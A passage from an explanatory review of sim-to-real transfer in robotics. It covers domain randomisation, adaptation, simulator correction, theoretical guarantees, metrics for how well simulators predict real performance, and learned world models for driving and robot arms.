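The ranges grew as the policy improved, so nobody had to guess them in advance. Besides the hand's physics, the program varied delays, sensor noise, lighting and camera positions. It also used random neural networks to disturb the simulated hand, to stand in for effects that nobody had modelled. Training ran for several months and used about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The real hand still solved only about a fifth of fully scrambled cubes.

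Some kinds of variation help more than others. In the robot-arm experiments of Jin and colleagues, varying the table's height and the camera's position improved success more than varying the background, the lighting and the clutter on the table. Varying all five together worked best.

### Working out the machine's properties while it runs

The steering gain of 0.5 was a compromise because the controller had no value for the car's delay. A controller that stores its recent commands and their effects can often estimate such unknowns, including the road's grip. For example, a van that brakes hard for 0.2 seconds loses 1.2 metres per second on good tarmac but only 0.6 on loose gravel. The van has to brake this way well before the stop line, or the estimate may come too late.

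A method called rapid motor adaptation trains this ability separately. In simulation, a walking policy first learns with access to a compressed description of hidden properties, such as friction and load. A second network then learns to estimate that description from the robot's recent motion. The simulator provides the correct description for this training, but the real robot has no access to it, so its policy uses the second network's estimate. The policy's weights stay fixed, and only the estimate changes. According to He and Xu, a four-legged Unitree A1 using this method adapted to new conditions within a fraction of a second.

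A single network with memory can do both jobs. Akkaya and colleagues gave the robot hand such a network and found signs that it adjusted its behaviour during use. The humanoid robot Digit walked outdoors using a network that took its recent observations and actions as input. Both networks trained in many versions of the simulator. If every version had the same friction, training would not teach a network to estimate it.

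It is less clear how often adaptation is worth the extra complexity. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) cites a comparison in which simply pushing the simulated robot with random forces during training worked about as well as adaptation. Random forces may be enough when the policy only needs to tolerate a disturbance, but they should help less when different machines require opposite actions.

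### Correcting the simulator with real data

Another approach leaves the simulator's equations alone and learns where they go wrong. If s is the machine's state, c the command and f the acceleration that the simulator predicts, the corrected acceleration is

f(s, c) + r(s, c)

where r is an error learned from recordings of the real machine. This can capture effects for which nobody has written an equation.

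Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues used this method for the racing drone Swift, as described in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023). They first trained a policy in simulation for 50 minutes, then used it to fly the drone on the real track for about 50 seconds in total while external cameras recorded its true position. They compared the real accelerations with the simulated ones. One model predicted the error at any moment by averaging the errors from the five most similar moments in the recordings. A second model, which included randomness, represented errors in the drone's own estimates of its position, speed and orientation. The team added both models to the simulator and trained the policy further.

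Swift raced three human champions on a track with seven gates, won 15 of 25 races, and recorded the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human time. Its onboard system responded in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots, so its advantage came from faster reactions as well as better control.

The team also ran tests in simulators with more realistic aerodynamics, noisier position estimates, or both. Swift completed the track in all of them, while a policy trained with randomisation but no flight data never completed a lap. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was not entirely fair. When they gave the other methods the same model of position errors, they improved, but only Swift completed the track reliably. This is good evidence that 50 seconds of the right flight data can help more than training on a wide range of guessed conditions. However,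 the corrections came from one drone on one track, and Swift could fail if the lighting changed.

Engineers can also correct the simulated robot's commands. A 2025 method called ASAP records a real robot's movements and learns how to alter those commands so that the simulated robot moves the same way. The policy then trains further in the altered simulator. According to He and Xu, ASAP produced agile whole-body movements on a Unitree G1 humanoid.

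Joint training uses real data to teach the policy directly. The program minimises

w × (error on real data) + (1 − w) × (error on simulated data)

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose there are 50 real demonstrations and 4,950 simulated ones. If every demonstration counts equally, the real ones have a weight of only 1%. With w = 0.5, they count as much as all the simulated ones together. *Physical AI* describes a study of robots pushing objects in which mixing the two throughout training worked better than training in simulation first and on real data afterwards. Further training on real data did not consistently improve the mixed policies.

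Even when simulation is not enough alone, it can greatly reduce the need for real data. He and Xu describe a grasping system that converted camera images into a plain, simulated style. It succeeded in 70% of real attempts with no real training grasps and 91% after 5,000 of them, which was comparable to a system trained on 580,000 real attempts.

### Why walking and flight came before handling

A drone in free flight touches nothing, and the forces on it change fairly smoothly with its speed, so Kaufmann and colleagues could represent the aerodynamic forces with short formulas fitted to flight data. Their policy also had to specify only a total thrust and a rate of rotation, because a simple onboard controller adjusted the motors to achieve them. The simulator predicted the commands to each motor to within 1%.

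When a robot walks, the contact is mostly between its feet and the ground. The feet stay the same, so engineers can measure the robot once and concentrate on its motors. A small slip matters little if the next step corrects it. Many walking policies use only joint and motion sensors, so engineers don't have to simulate camera images.

When a robot handles objects, contact is the task, and each new object has its own shape, weight and friction. He and Xu explain that touch depends on stiff, rapid forces and on tiny surface details that robot models leave out. Cloth is harder still because it can fold in countless ways. In a 2018 experiment, a policy trained in randomised simulators succeeded about 90% of the time at the easiest cloth task, but only 40% at folding diagonally and 47% at hanging.

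OpenAI had a robot hand turning a block in 2018, before the ANYmal results, but the hand handled one familiar block at a fixed workstation. A general-purpose robot has to pick up objects that nobody has measured.

Later results in walking have surpassed the 2019 ANYmal work. By 2022 researchers could train ANYmal in under four minutes for flat ground and about 20 minutes for rough ground, by simulating thousands of robots at once. *ANYmal Parkour* (2023) describes the robot climbing onto a platform 0.9 metres high. In 2025 researchers trained policies on about a thousand simulated robots of different designs. The policies worked on two real robots, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid H1, neither of which was among the simulated designs. Almost all the evidence in that study came from simulation, as He and Xu note.

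Controllers trained in simulation have also become better at handling objects, though those trained on real data still do better. SplatSim, a 2025 system, replaced the simulator's artificial images with reconstructions of real scenes. Its policies succeeded in 86% of real trials without any real training data, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data. The simulator still made errors in modeling contact, which may explain some of the difference.

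In driving, the car's own motion is usually easier to simulate than other road users, as Stanley's simple steering rule suggests. Engineers can measure a motor's behavior once, but they cannot do the same for other road users. Varying friction or mass in simulation also does not prepare a controller for what another driver might do.

The methods are hard to rank from these successes because most systems combine several of them. He and Xu examined 185 papers, taking from each one claim of successful transfer from simulation or another source of knowledge. Only 15 papers tested the claim with a suitable comparison and reported how much the results varied, and He and Xu found no independent replications. The best-supported advice is therefore fairly modest. Engineers should measure what they can, especially the motors, and randomise what they remain unsure about. They should then use real runs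 to look for errors that both steps missed.

### When randomisation is guaranteed to help

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove that a policy trained only in randomised simulators can come close to the best possible policy for the real machine. They assume a finite set of simulators, one of which matches the machine exactly, and measure closeness by how much less the policy scores on the machine than the best policy would.

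The proof begins with a policy whose shortfall is at most C in each of the M simulators. Randomisation picks the policy with the highest average score, so its average shortfall is also at most C. Because no shortfall can be negative, the worst case is that the chosen policy is perfect in every other simulator and falls short only on the real machine, by at most MC. A wide range is therefore risky, because the policy can do well on average and still do badly in the simulator that matches the real machine.

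The rest of the proof shows that C can be small if the policy has memory, since it can learn from experience which simulator it is in. If a run lasts H steps and the machine can get from any state to any other in D steps on average, the shortfall is at most a constant times

D√(M³H log(MH))

This bound grows more slowly than H, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero as H increases. But the run may have to be very long. With D = 10 and M = 100, and ignoring the constant and the logarithm, the bound falls below the maximum possible score only after 100 million steps, which takes 23 days at 50 steps a second. The theorem helps to explain why randomisation can work, but it does not predict how well a particular robot will perform.

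Practice meets the theorem's conditions only in part:

| Condition | How far practice meets it |
|---|---|
| One simulator matches the real machine | Almost never exactly, because every simulator leaves something out |
| The machine can recover from any state | ANYmal can get up after many falls, but a crashed drone usually cannot |
| The policy has memory | OpenAI's hand had it; Swift's policy used only its current estimates and its previous command |
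| Training finds the policy with the best average score | Nobody can usually check this for a large neural network |

If the range of simulators is continuous, the policy's score must also change smoothly across simulators close to the real machine, and training must sample those simulators often enough.

A policy can be unsafe on a real machine even if the simulators it was trained in were close to reality. *SPiDR* (2025) gives an example with a limit on how much harm a policy may cause. The action with the highest reward stays within the limit in every simulator but slightly exceeds it in reality. A policy trained with randomisation always chooses that action, however close the simulators are to reality. An engineer could avoid this by setting a stricter limit in training than the real machine must meet.

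Stronger results exist for linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the command, plus noise. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) fit such a system to data from N experiments and randomise around the fitted values. They bound the performance gap between the resulting controller and the best possible one. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and the other grows with the spread of the randomisation. The second part remains, however much data engineers collect, unless they narrow the spread as the measurements improve. If they do, the gap shrinks at the fastest rate that any method can achieve.

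Designing for the best-fit model alone achieves the same rate, so the proof gives randomisation no advantage when data are plentiful. When data are scarce, the best fit may be badly wrong. Designing for the worst plausible case is then safer, though it can be too cautious as data accumulate. In the numerical experiments of Fujinami and colleagues, randomisation fell between these two approaches. Legged robots and robotic hands are nonlinear. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) proves that a training method converges for linear systems and leaves nonlinear ones to future work.

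Engineers can also fit the whole range of values to recordings of the real machine. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, prove that, under certain conditions, the fitted range shrinks to the true values as recordings accumulate. The simulator must be able to represent the real machine, and the recordings must distinguish the true values from all others. For the van with slow brakes, stopping distances from a single speed would not meet the second condition, no matter how many stops the engineer recorded.

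## How is it measured whether a simulator predicts reality?

Engineers check a simulator's predictions by running the same controllers in simulation and on the real machine and comparing the scores. A simulator can rank the controllers correctly and still get their success rates wrong, so the accuracy of the ranking and the accuracy of the success rates need separate measures.

### Correlation and rank

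Suppose an engineer tests four controllers in both settings and gets these success rates:

| Controller | Simulation | Reality | Simulation minus reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs of scores come to lying on a straight line. If x is a simulated score, y the real one, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, it is

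r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The Pearson correlation coefficient, r, ranges from −1 to 1. Here the averages are 0.7 and 0.4. The products of the paired deviations from these averages add up to 0.09, and the squared deviations add up to 0.10 for each variable, so r = 0.09/√(0.10 × 0.10) = 0.9.

Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to the controllers' places in the order. With N controllers and no ties, it simplifies to

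ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (N(N² − 1))

where d is the difference between a controller's two places. Only A and B change places, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out weaknesses in both measures. The Pearson correlation falls if the relation between the scores is curved, even when the simulator ranks the controllers correctly. It also depends heavily on which controllers are tested. If the engineer had tried only A and B, the correlation would have been −1, although their real success rates differ by just 0.1. Rank correlation is unaffected by such a curve, but it counts a swap between two nearly equal controllers the same as a swap between a good one and a bad one.

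Their alternative is the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. For each controller, we find the others that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it and take the largest gap in real performance between it and any of them. If there are none, the value is zero. MMRV is the average of these values across controllers, and lower is better. In the example the values are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, which gives an MMRV of 0.05. If B's real success rate had been 0.9 instead of 0.6, the rank correlation would still be 0.8, but MMRV would rise to 0.2 because choosing A over B would lower the real success rate by 0.4 instead of 0.1.

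This simulator ranks controllers well and does fairly well by all three measures, but it overstates success rates by 0.3 on average. A customer who expects controller A to succeed 90% of the time will see it succeed half the time. None of the measures reflects this error, because subtracting 0.3 from every simulated score would leave all three unchanged.

*DREAM* (2026) reports a real case of this, with the error in the other direction. It compares three robot-arm policies on two tasks, using simulated scenes reconstructed from the real ones. The Pearson correlations were 0.98 and 0.99, and MMRV was zero. But in every case except one, simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success. The perfect ranking is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a random guess puts three policies in the right order one time in six.

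### The robots that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to measure how well a simulator predicts reality for robots that navigate indoors. They argued that a simulator should be judged mainly by whether a model that outperforms another in simulation also does so in reality, and less by how realistic the simulator is. They loaded a 3D scan of a laboratory into the Habitat simulator, then ran nine navigation models both in the simulated laboratory and on a small wheeled robot in the real one.

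With the settings used for a 2019 Habitat competition, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. The main cause was that simulated robots could slide along a wall after hitting it. The models had learned to use this to take shortcuts, but the real robot stopped when it touched a wall. A few changes to the simulator's settings raised the correlation to 0.844. On a second score, which also rewards short routes, the number of model pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 9 to 5 out of 36. The team chose the new settings because they raised the correlation, so 0.844 is better evidence of how much tuning can help than of how well Habitat would rank a tenth model.

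Li and colleagues worked with policies that had learned from real robots and so had no chance to learn a simulator's faults. Such policies can still fail in simulation just because the images look unfamiliar, so they put photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects. They also adjusted the simulated arm until it followed recorded commands much as the real one did. Their simulated environments, called SIMPLER, are meant to rank policies in the same order as real-world tests, not to reproduce their exact success rates.

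### Why the studies of 2026 disagree

Two recent studies of robot arms seem to contradict each other. In *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) evaluated nine models on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated part and a real part. They found rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.58 between the two parts, depending on the score, and concluded that performance in simulation cannot represent real-world performance. In *H2RBench*, Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared four methods of teaching robots from videos of people. They found a Pearson correlation of 0.89, a rank correlation of 0.85 and an MMRV of 0.06, and called simulation broadly predictive.

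The correlations measure different things. Xiao and colleagues pooled 16 results, one for each method on each of four tasks. A pooled correlation can be high because the simulator gets the difficulty of the tasks right, even if it doesn't show which method is better. Suppose two controllers score 0.9 and 0.8 on an easy task in simulation, but 0.8 and 0.9 in reality. On a hard task they score 0.2 and 0.1 in simulation, but 0.1 and 0.2 in reality. The worse controller scores higher in simulation on both tasks, yet the correlation over all four pairs of scores is 0.96.

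Xiao and colleagues pooled the results because four methods are too few for a stable correlation on any one task. Their MMRV avoids this problem because they calculated it for each task and then averaged. The MMRV was zero for putting a mug on a plate and below 0.04 for two other tasks, but 0.17 for stacking bowls, where small errors in shape and contact matter more. So the evidence that their simulator ranks methods correctly is good for the first three tasks and weak for stacking bowls.

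The nine models in the other study were tested on largely different tasks in the simulated and real parts of RoboDojo, with only six in common. A low correlation between the two parts could therefore come from the difference in tasks rather than from the simulator. The six shared tasks are more informative. On these, the models generally made less progress in reality than in simulation, and the gap was largest on tasks that need precise alignment or complicated contact, such as hanging up mugs and inserting tubes.

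The models also succeeded so rarely that chance could easily change their order. Eight of the nine had real success rates below 5%. The published percentages are consistent with about 170 real trials for most models. If so, InternVLA-A1 came second with eight successes, and two models tied for sixth with three each. InternVLA-A1 had tied for seventh in simulation, and leaving it out raises the rank correlation for success from 0.58 to 0.84. For a correlation of 0.58 among nine models, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.14 to 0.90, so the simulator could be nearly useless or very good.

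A simulator's predictions also depend on how closely its scenes match the real ones. Xiao and colleagues reconstructed theirs from real workspaces. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared two kinds of simulation on four tasks. The correlation with real performance was −0.475 for a general benchmark and 0.895 for simulations built to resemble the real experiments. But a close match may not always be necessary if the real scores are accurate. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) took its real scores from other groups' evaluations, including 752 attempts at picking things up, and found a rank correlation of 0.98 for that skill. For opening and closing things, where there were fewer attempts, the correlations were positive but less certain. In *RoboWorld* (2026), even a learned world model ranked eight policies well, with a correlation of 0.989.

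*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares simulators more fairly because it used the same five policies and matched tasks throughout. It changed the camera image, the table layout, the wording of the instruction or the object to handle, then calculated a rank correlation for each kind of change and averaged them. The averages were 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. SIMPLER's average leaves out new objects, which it did not cover.

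The correlations behind these averages varied widely. VLA-Arena's rank correlation was 0 when the camera image changed and 1 when the instruction did. With only five policies, a couple of swaps in the ranking can change the correlation a lot. The real scores were also uncertain. For each kind of change, the study ran each policy five times on each of nine tasks, or about 45 real trials, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The results suggest, but do not establish, that REALM is the best of the three for these tasks.

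Training the policies briefly in REALM before testing them there raised REALM's average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875, probably because the policies got used to its images. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the policies' sensitivity to the changes matched reality less well than with no extra training. As with Habitat, the researchers found the best setting by comparing the results with reality, so a new set of policies would be a stronger test.

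Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RobotAgentBench*, tested three systems on household tasks in a real home and a simulated copy of it, with 30 trials per task in each. Codex is a coding agent that writes programs to control the robot. The other two are learned policies. The scores are out of 100:

| System | All five skills: simulation | All five skills: reality | Handling objects: simulation | Handling objects: reality | Open-ended chores: simulation | Open-ended chores: reality |
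|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 34.2 | 31.9 | 35.8 | 33.0 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 17.8 | 13.5 | 11.8 | 10.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| OpenWAM-Alpha | 8.5 | 8.2 | 14.5 | 10.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

The overall ranking is the same in simulation and in the real home, but the two learned policies swap ranks on handling objects and on open-ended chores. Those swaps matter little, because the policies' real scores differ by a point or less. Codex is so far ahead that even a crude simulator would probably have ranked it first. The simulator's errors are larger on individual skills. InternVLA-A1.5 scored 42.7 in simulation at coping with disturbances, such as a person moving the coffee machine, but 30.0 in the real home.

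### Adding a few real trials to many simulated ones

If a simulator's forecasts are off by a steady amount, engineers can measure the error and correct for it. They run many simulated trials, and then repeat a random sample of the same situations on the real machine. The estimate of real performance is

(average simulated score) + (average of real minus simulated score on the paired trials)

Suppose a van completes 95% of 10,000 simulated turns. Engineers pick 100 of these turns at random and drive them for real. The van completes 94 of the 100 in simulation and 85 on the road, an average difference of −0.09, so the estimated completion rate on the road is 0.95 − 0.09 = 0.86. The real trials alone would have given 0.85. The estimate is 0.01 higher because the simulation showed that the 100 turns were slightly harder than usual.

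This estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is, because any steady error appears in both terms and cancels out. A bad simulator makes the estimate less precise. Let σ² be the variance of a single score, the same in simulation and reality, and let ρ now be the correlation between the simulated and real results of the same trial. The variance of the difference between them is

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2(1 − ρ)σ²

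If simulation is unlimited, the first term of the estimate has no random error, and the estimate's variance is 2(1 − ρ)σ²/n for n pairs. Using n real trials alone would give σ²/n. With ρ = 0.9, the variance is a fifth as large, so 100 pairs give an estimate as precise as 500 real trials would. With ρ = 0.5, the two variances are equal and the simulation doesn't help, and with a lower ρ it makes the estimate worse.

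Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, avoid this loss by multiplying the simulated scores by a weight, which shrinks towards zero as the correlation does. With the best weight and k extra simulated trials, the variance is

(σ²/n) · (1 − ρ²k/(k + n))

When k is very large, this approaches (1 − ρ²)σ²/n. The table shows how many real trials 100 pairs would then be worth:

| Correlation between paired trials | Plain difference | Best weight |
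|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 526 |
| 0.7 | 167 | 196 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 133 |
| 0 | 50 | 100 |

The correlation in this table compares single trials of the same controller, whereas the one reported in the benchmark studies compares the average scores of different controllers. For example, two controllers could succeed 80% and 60% of the time in both simulation and reality, while each one's failures in simulation are unrelated to its failures in reality. The simulator would rank them perfectly and predict their success rates exactly, yet the correlation between paired trials would be zero. The simulator would save no real trials, because engineers could not know that its predictions were right without testing them on the machine.

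Luo and colleagues found both very strong and very weak correlations between simulated and real results. In one test, they estimated how close a car came to other vehicles on average, using 138 real drives through intersections, simulated copies of those drives and 781 further simulated drives. The paired results had a correlation of 0.995, and the 138 pairs were as informative as 807 real drives. Much of this agreement is probably because the simulator reconstructed the scenes from recordings, including the positions of the other vehicles. In another test, which measured how well a four-legged robot kept to its commanded speed, the correlation over 200 pairs was only 0.07, and the simulation added almost no information.

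The team then used 50 of those pairs to train a program that predicts the real result from the simulated one and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. Luo and colleagues say the benefit is equivalent to running 38% more real tests, but they don't count the 50 pairs used for training. The variance was only about 6% lower than it would have been from averaging all 200 real results.

Robot arms seem to lie in between. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tested policies that pick up toy food and kitchen items, pairing 60 real objects with digital copies. For one policy, the correlation between paired real and simulated results was 0.72, and adding up to 700 simulations reduced the number of real trials needed by over a quarter. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was about a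 fifth. When the team left out the hardest starting position, the second policy succeeded on most objects, the correlation dropped to −0.05, and the simulations no longer reduced the number of real trials needed.

Badithela and colleagues' method gives a confidence interval that holds for any number of trials, provided the real and simulated situations come from the same distribution. That condition is hard to meet, and they acknowledge that no large enough collection of matched real and digital objects exists. The team had about 120 real objects and took the extra simulated ones from a digital library, after removing those that had no real counterpart. If the library's objects were still easier to grasp than the real ones, the estimate would be too high, and the paired trials could not correct it.

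Pairing trials can be impractical because a robot rarely starts twice from exactly the same position. *X4Val* (2026) describes a method that needs no paired trials, and uses it to combine 5,000 simulated attempts at stacking blocks with 100 real ones. In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) propose using simulations to bet on whether the next real result will be above or below the average so far, and giving the result more weight if the bet was large. They prove that this method beats an ordinary average only if the weights reduce variance by more than the squared bias they introduce. At least one benchmark, described in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), already includes the simple correction.

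All these methods estimate an average. If a dangerous failure happens once in 100,000 drives, 100 paired drives will almost certainly not include it, so the correction cannot show that the simulator leaves it out.

### Finding faults

Engineers who use a simulator to find bugs care less about its forecasts than about how many real faults it reproduces and how many of the failures it produces are real.

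Sotiropoulos, Waeselynck and colleagues studied the first of these in *Can Robot Navigation Bugs Be Found in Simulation?* (2017). They analysed the triggers and effects of known bugs in a university's navigation software for outdoor robots. They concluded that most of the bugs could show up even in a low-fidelity simulation. Alice's fault, which a fairly simple simulator reproduced, is consistent with this conclusion.

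However, reproducing a known bug is much easier than finding an unknown one. An engineer who knows what triggers the bug may need only one run. If the trigger comes up in one of every 1,000 random situations, a random search has a 63% chance of including it in 1,000 runs and needs about 3,000 runs to reach 95%.

Testers also need a way to tell when a run has gone wrong. They call this the oracle problem, which Sotiropoulos and colleagues also discuss. A program can easily detect a crash, but a robot that reaches its goal after a pointless detour may pass every check.

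A simulator can also mislead engineers about which weakness to fix first. *A Practical Recipe* measured how much each kind of change hurt the policies, on a scale from 0 for the least harmful to 1 for the most. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects scored 1.00, a new layout 0.68, a reworded instruction 0.24 and a changed image 0.01. REALM gave the same order. In VLA-Arena, unfamiliar objects scored only 0.30 and a new layout was the most harmful, so engineers who relied on it would have worked on layouts first.

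## Can a learned world model replace a hand-built simulator?

In a hand-built simulator such as Gazebo, programmers write the equations of motion and model every object in the scene. A learned world model has no such equations or objects. It is a neural network that engineers train on recordings, usually video, to predict what a robot's cameras will show after each action. Let o₀ be a real starting image, a₁, a₂ and so on the robot's actions, and o₁, o₂ and so on the images that follow. The network gives a run of N steps the probability

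p(o₁ | o₀, a₁) × p(o₂ | o₀, o₁, a₂) × … × p(o_N | o₀, …, o_(N−1), a_N)

Each new image depends on all the earlier images and the latest action. To test a policy, engineers show it the latest generated image, pass the action it chooses to the network, and repeat. Many of these networks generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in several steps, so different starting noise produces different futures.

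*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (Basant, Kar and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned world model trained on about 21,000 hours of driving. When simulating four cameras, it generates 16 frames at a time, or 0.53 seconds of video. The simulated car keeps to its planned path until the next batch begins. At 30 miles per hour, the car travels about 7 metres in that time, so the simulator can't show what it would do if it could react sooner.

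### Rebuilding a street or generating one

Scene reconstruction also starts from recordings, but it rebuilds one particular place. Software fits a three-dimensional model to the recorded images, often building it from a huge number of small coloured blobs (a method called 3D Gaussian splatting). Engineers can then view that place from a slightly different position. The model closely resembles the real place, but it has gaps in areas the recording car's cameras didn't capture.

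Basant and colleagues ran the same simulated drives through OmniDreams and through NuRec, NVIDIA's reconstruction simulator, and compared the videos statistically with real ones. The two sets of videos were about equally realistic near the recorded path, but NuRec's deteriorated much faster as the drives moved away from it.

Some systems combine the two methods. The Seoul World Model looks up a photograph taken near the simulated position and uses it to guide the generated image, so that the model doesn't invent the streets (The Decoder, *Naver's Seoul World Model uses actual street view data*).

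Realistic images do not determine where the other cars go. OmniDreams generates its images from a simple map of lanes and boxes, and a separate program moves the boxes. It therefore mainly replaces O, the part of a simulator that relates the state of the world to the sensors, and leaves most of T to other software. If the boxes follow recorded paths, the other cars do not react to the tested car, as in log replay.

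### Traffic that reacts

*BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA and the Korean university KAIST, has the network predict the traffic as well. From one camera image, it generates a video from the driver's viewpoint and a matching overhead diagram of the road, with vehicles as coloured boxes. Motion is hard to learn from the driver's view alone, because cars hide one another and a distant car crosses fewer pixels than a near one at the same speed. In the diagram, a pixel always covers about 14 centimetres. To move the tested car 7 metres forward, the software shifts the last diagram by about 48 pixels, which shows how the scene would look if nothing else moved. The network uses the shifted diagram as a guide to predict how the other vehicles move.

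Seo and colleagues measured how closely the videos followed a requested path. On one set of recordings, the average error was 3.8 metres, compared with 5.9 metres for a version of OmniDreams without the diagram. An error of 3.8 metres is still about the width of a traffic lane, although it includes the car being ahead of or behind schedule and errors in estimating its position from the video.

Twenty-five people compared the traffic in pairs of videos, one from BirdDreams and one from the OmniDreams variant, in which the tested car departed from its recorded path. Both systems received a road map but had to predict the other vehicles. The participants found BirdDreams' traffic more realistic in 57% of the 375 comparisons and the OmniDreams variant's in 24%, and rated the rest equal. They also marked the faults in the video they liked less. When BirdDreams lost, the most common complaint was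 that vehicles failed to react, which came up in 11% of all comparisons, or nearly half of those BirdDreams lost.

This is good evidence that BirdDreams looks more plausible than the alternative, but weaker evidence about real drivers, since the manoeuvres never took place and nobody knows how the drivers would have responded. Seo and colleagues also show a crossing car that stops for the tested car, and a following car that slows down after the tested car cuts in. These are selected examples, so we can't tell from them how often the model gets such reactions right.

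The driverless-taxi company Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind, and trained it to produce laser readings as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's route, rearrange the road and other road users, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The announcement presents only demonstrations, with no measurement of how well the model predicts real drives.

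Baidu presented its simulated city, Apollo World, in November 2026. *AI开始教AI开车* (机器之心, 2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, describes each vehicle and pedestrian in it as an AI agent with its own goals. Engineers can make the traffic denser or the drivers more aggressive. Apollo World takes the tested car's steering, throttle and brake commands and generates the next camera images and laser readings. Baidu showed it running complete taxi trips.

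The same report cites an estimate by industry analysts that Apollo World can simulate 100,000 kilometres a day. In *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026), a Baidu manager told Gasgoo that each new version of the driving software covers more than 700,000 kilometres on real roads with a safety operator before it carries passengers. At the estimated rate, Apollo World would simulate that distance in about a week. But the distance simulated doesn't show whether its pedestrians step into the road as real ones do.

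NVIDIA also tested whether OmniDreams ranks driving policies correctly. Basant and colleagues ran four policies through 501 scenes in both OmniDreams and NuRec, and the policies ranked in the same order by total collisions and road departures. However, three of the four were the same policy with four, two and one cameras, which most engineers could have ranked without a simulator. The test also compared OmniDreams with a reconstruction rather than with real driving. Finally, the main reason to generate a scene is to let the car leave its recorded path, but the test counted incidents only while the car was within 4 metres of that path.

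### Robots tested in generated worlds

Researchers can check a learned model better with robot arms, because they can repeat its simulated tests on hardware. For *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues adapted Google's video generator Veo 2 to predict the views from a two-armed robot's four cameras. They tested eight policies on five tasks and ran more than 1,600 real trials for comparison. The model ranked the policies accurately on familiar tasks but underestimated their success rates.

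They then edited the starting images to add an unfamiliar toy or coloured cloth, and built the same scenes on a real table. For the best policy, the correlation between predicted and real success across these four kinds of change was 0.86, which is imprecise because there were so few kinds. The videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a more familiar banana.

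The most useful result was about safety. In one generated scene, the team told the robot to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. When the team recreated both scenes with props, the real robot made the same mistakes. Finding such behaviour first in a generated world is safer than finding it with a person at the table. But two confirmed examples don't show how many other predicted dangers would be false alarms.

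Other models err in the opposite direction. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) tested two world models, and both made the tasks easier than they really were. It compared three policies on three tasks, with five real and 11 generated runs of each. *WorldEval* (2025) reports a strong correlation with more than 1,000 real trials. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) has the best agreement on success rates. Its model learned how attempts fail as well as how they succeed, and its predictions differed from the real rates by an average of 2.4 percentage points.

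It can also be difficult to tell whether a generated run succeeded, because objects sometimes vanish from the video. If a cup disappears after the robot picks it up, the policy has not necessarily failed. *RoboWorld*, whose model ranked eight policies well, has another AI model score each video from 0 to 5 and give partial credit for what the robot achieved before the error. With simple success rates instead of partial credit, the rank correlation with real results fell from 0.970 to 0.922. However, partial credit gives the same score to a policy that would have dropped the cup a moment later as to one that would have held on to it.

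The RoboWorld team also edited its starting images to show places such as a spacecraft and a mine tunnel. Scores in these scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with real results from ordinary settings, so the new backgrounds hardly changed the ranking in the generated world. It is unknown whether a real mine would change it.

### Why long runs go wrong

A network usually trains by predicting the next image from real earlier images, but in use, after the start, it has only images it generated itself. Small flaws in one image therefore carry into the next and build up. Basant and colleagues split 20-second OmniDreams videos into four equal parts and measured each part's statistical distance from real video. The distance rose from 96 in the first five seconds to 268 in the last five. Without a training stage designed for long videos, it rose from 109 to 409. Choromanski and colleagues limited their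 tests to eight seconds, and RoboWorld ran for 30 seconds.

RoboWorld found in experiments that training the network on its own images, an obvious remedy, can weaken the link between actions and results. Suppose a generated cup has drifted 3 centimetres to the left. In the recording, the gripper closes where the real cup stood and lifts it. If engineers train the network to continue from the drifted image to the recorded result, it learns that a gripper can lift a cup by closing beside it. The videos still look fine, but they can show badly aimed grasps succeeding. RoboWorld reduces the problem by training on a mixture of slightly imperfect and recorded images.

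### Actions missing from the recordings

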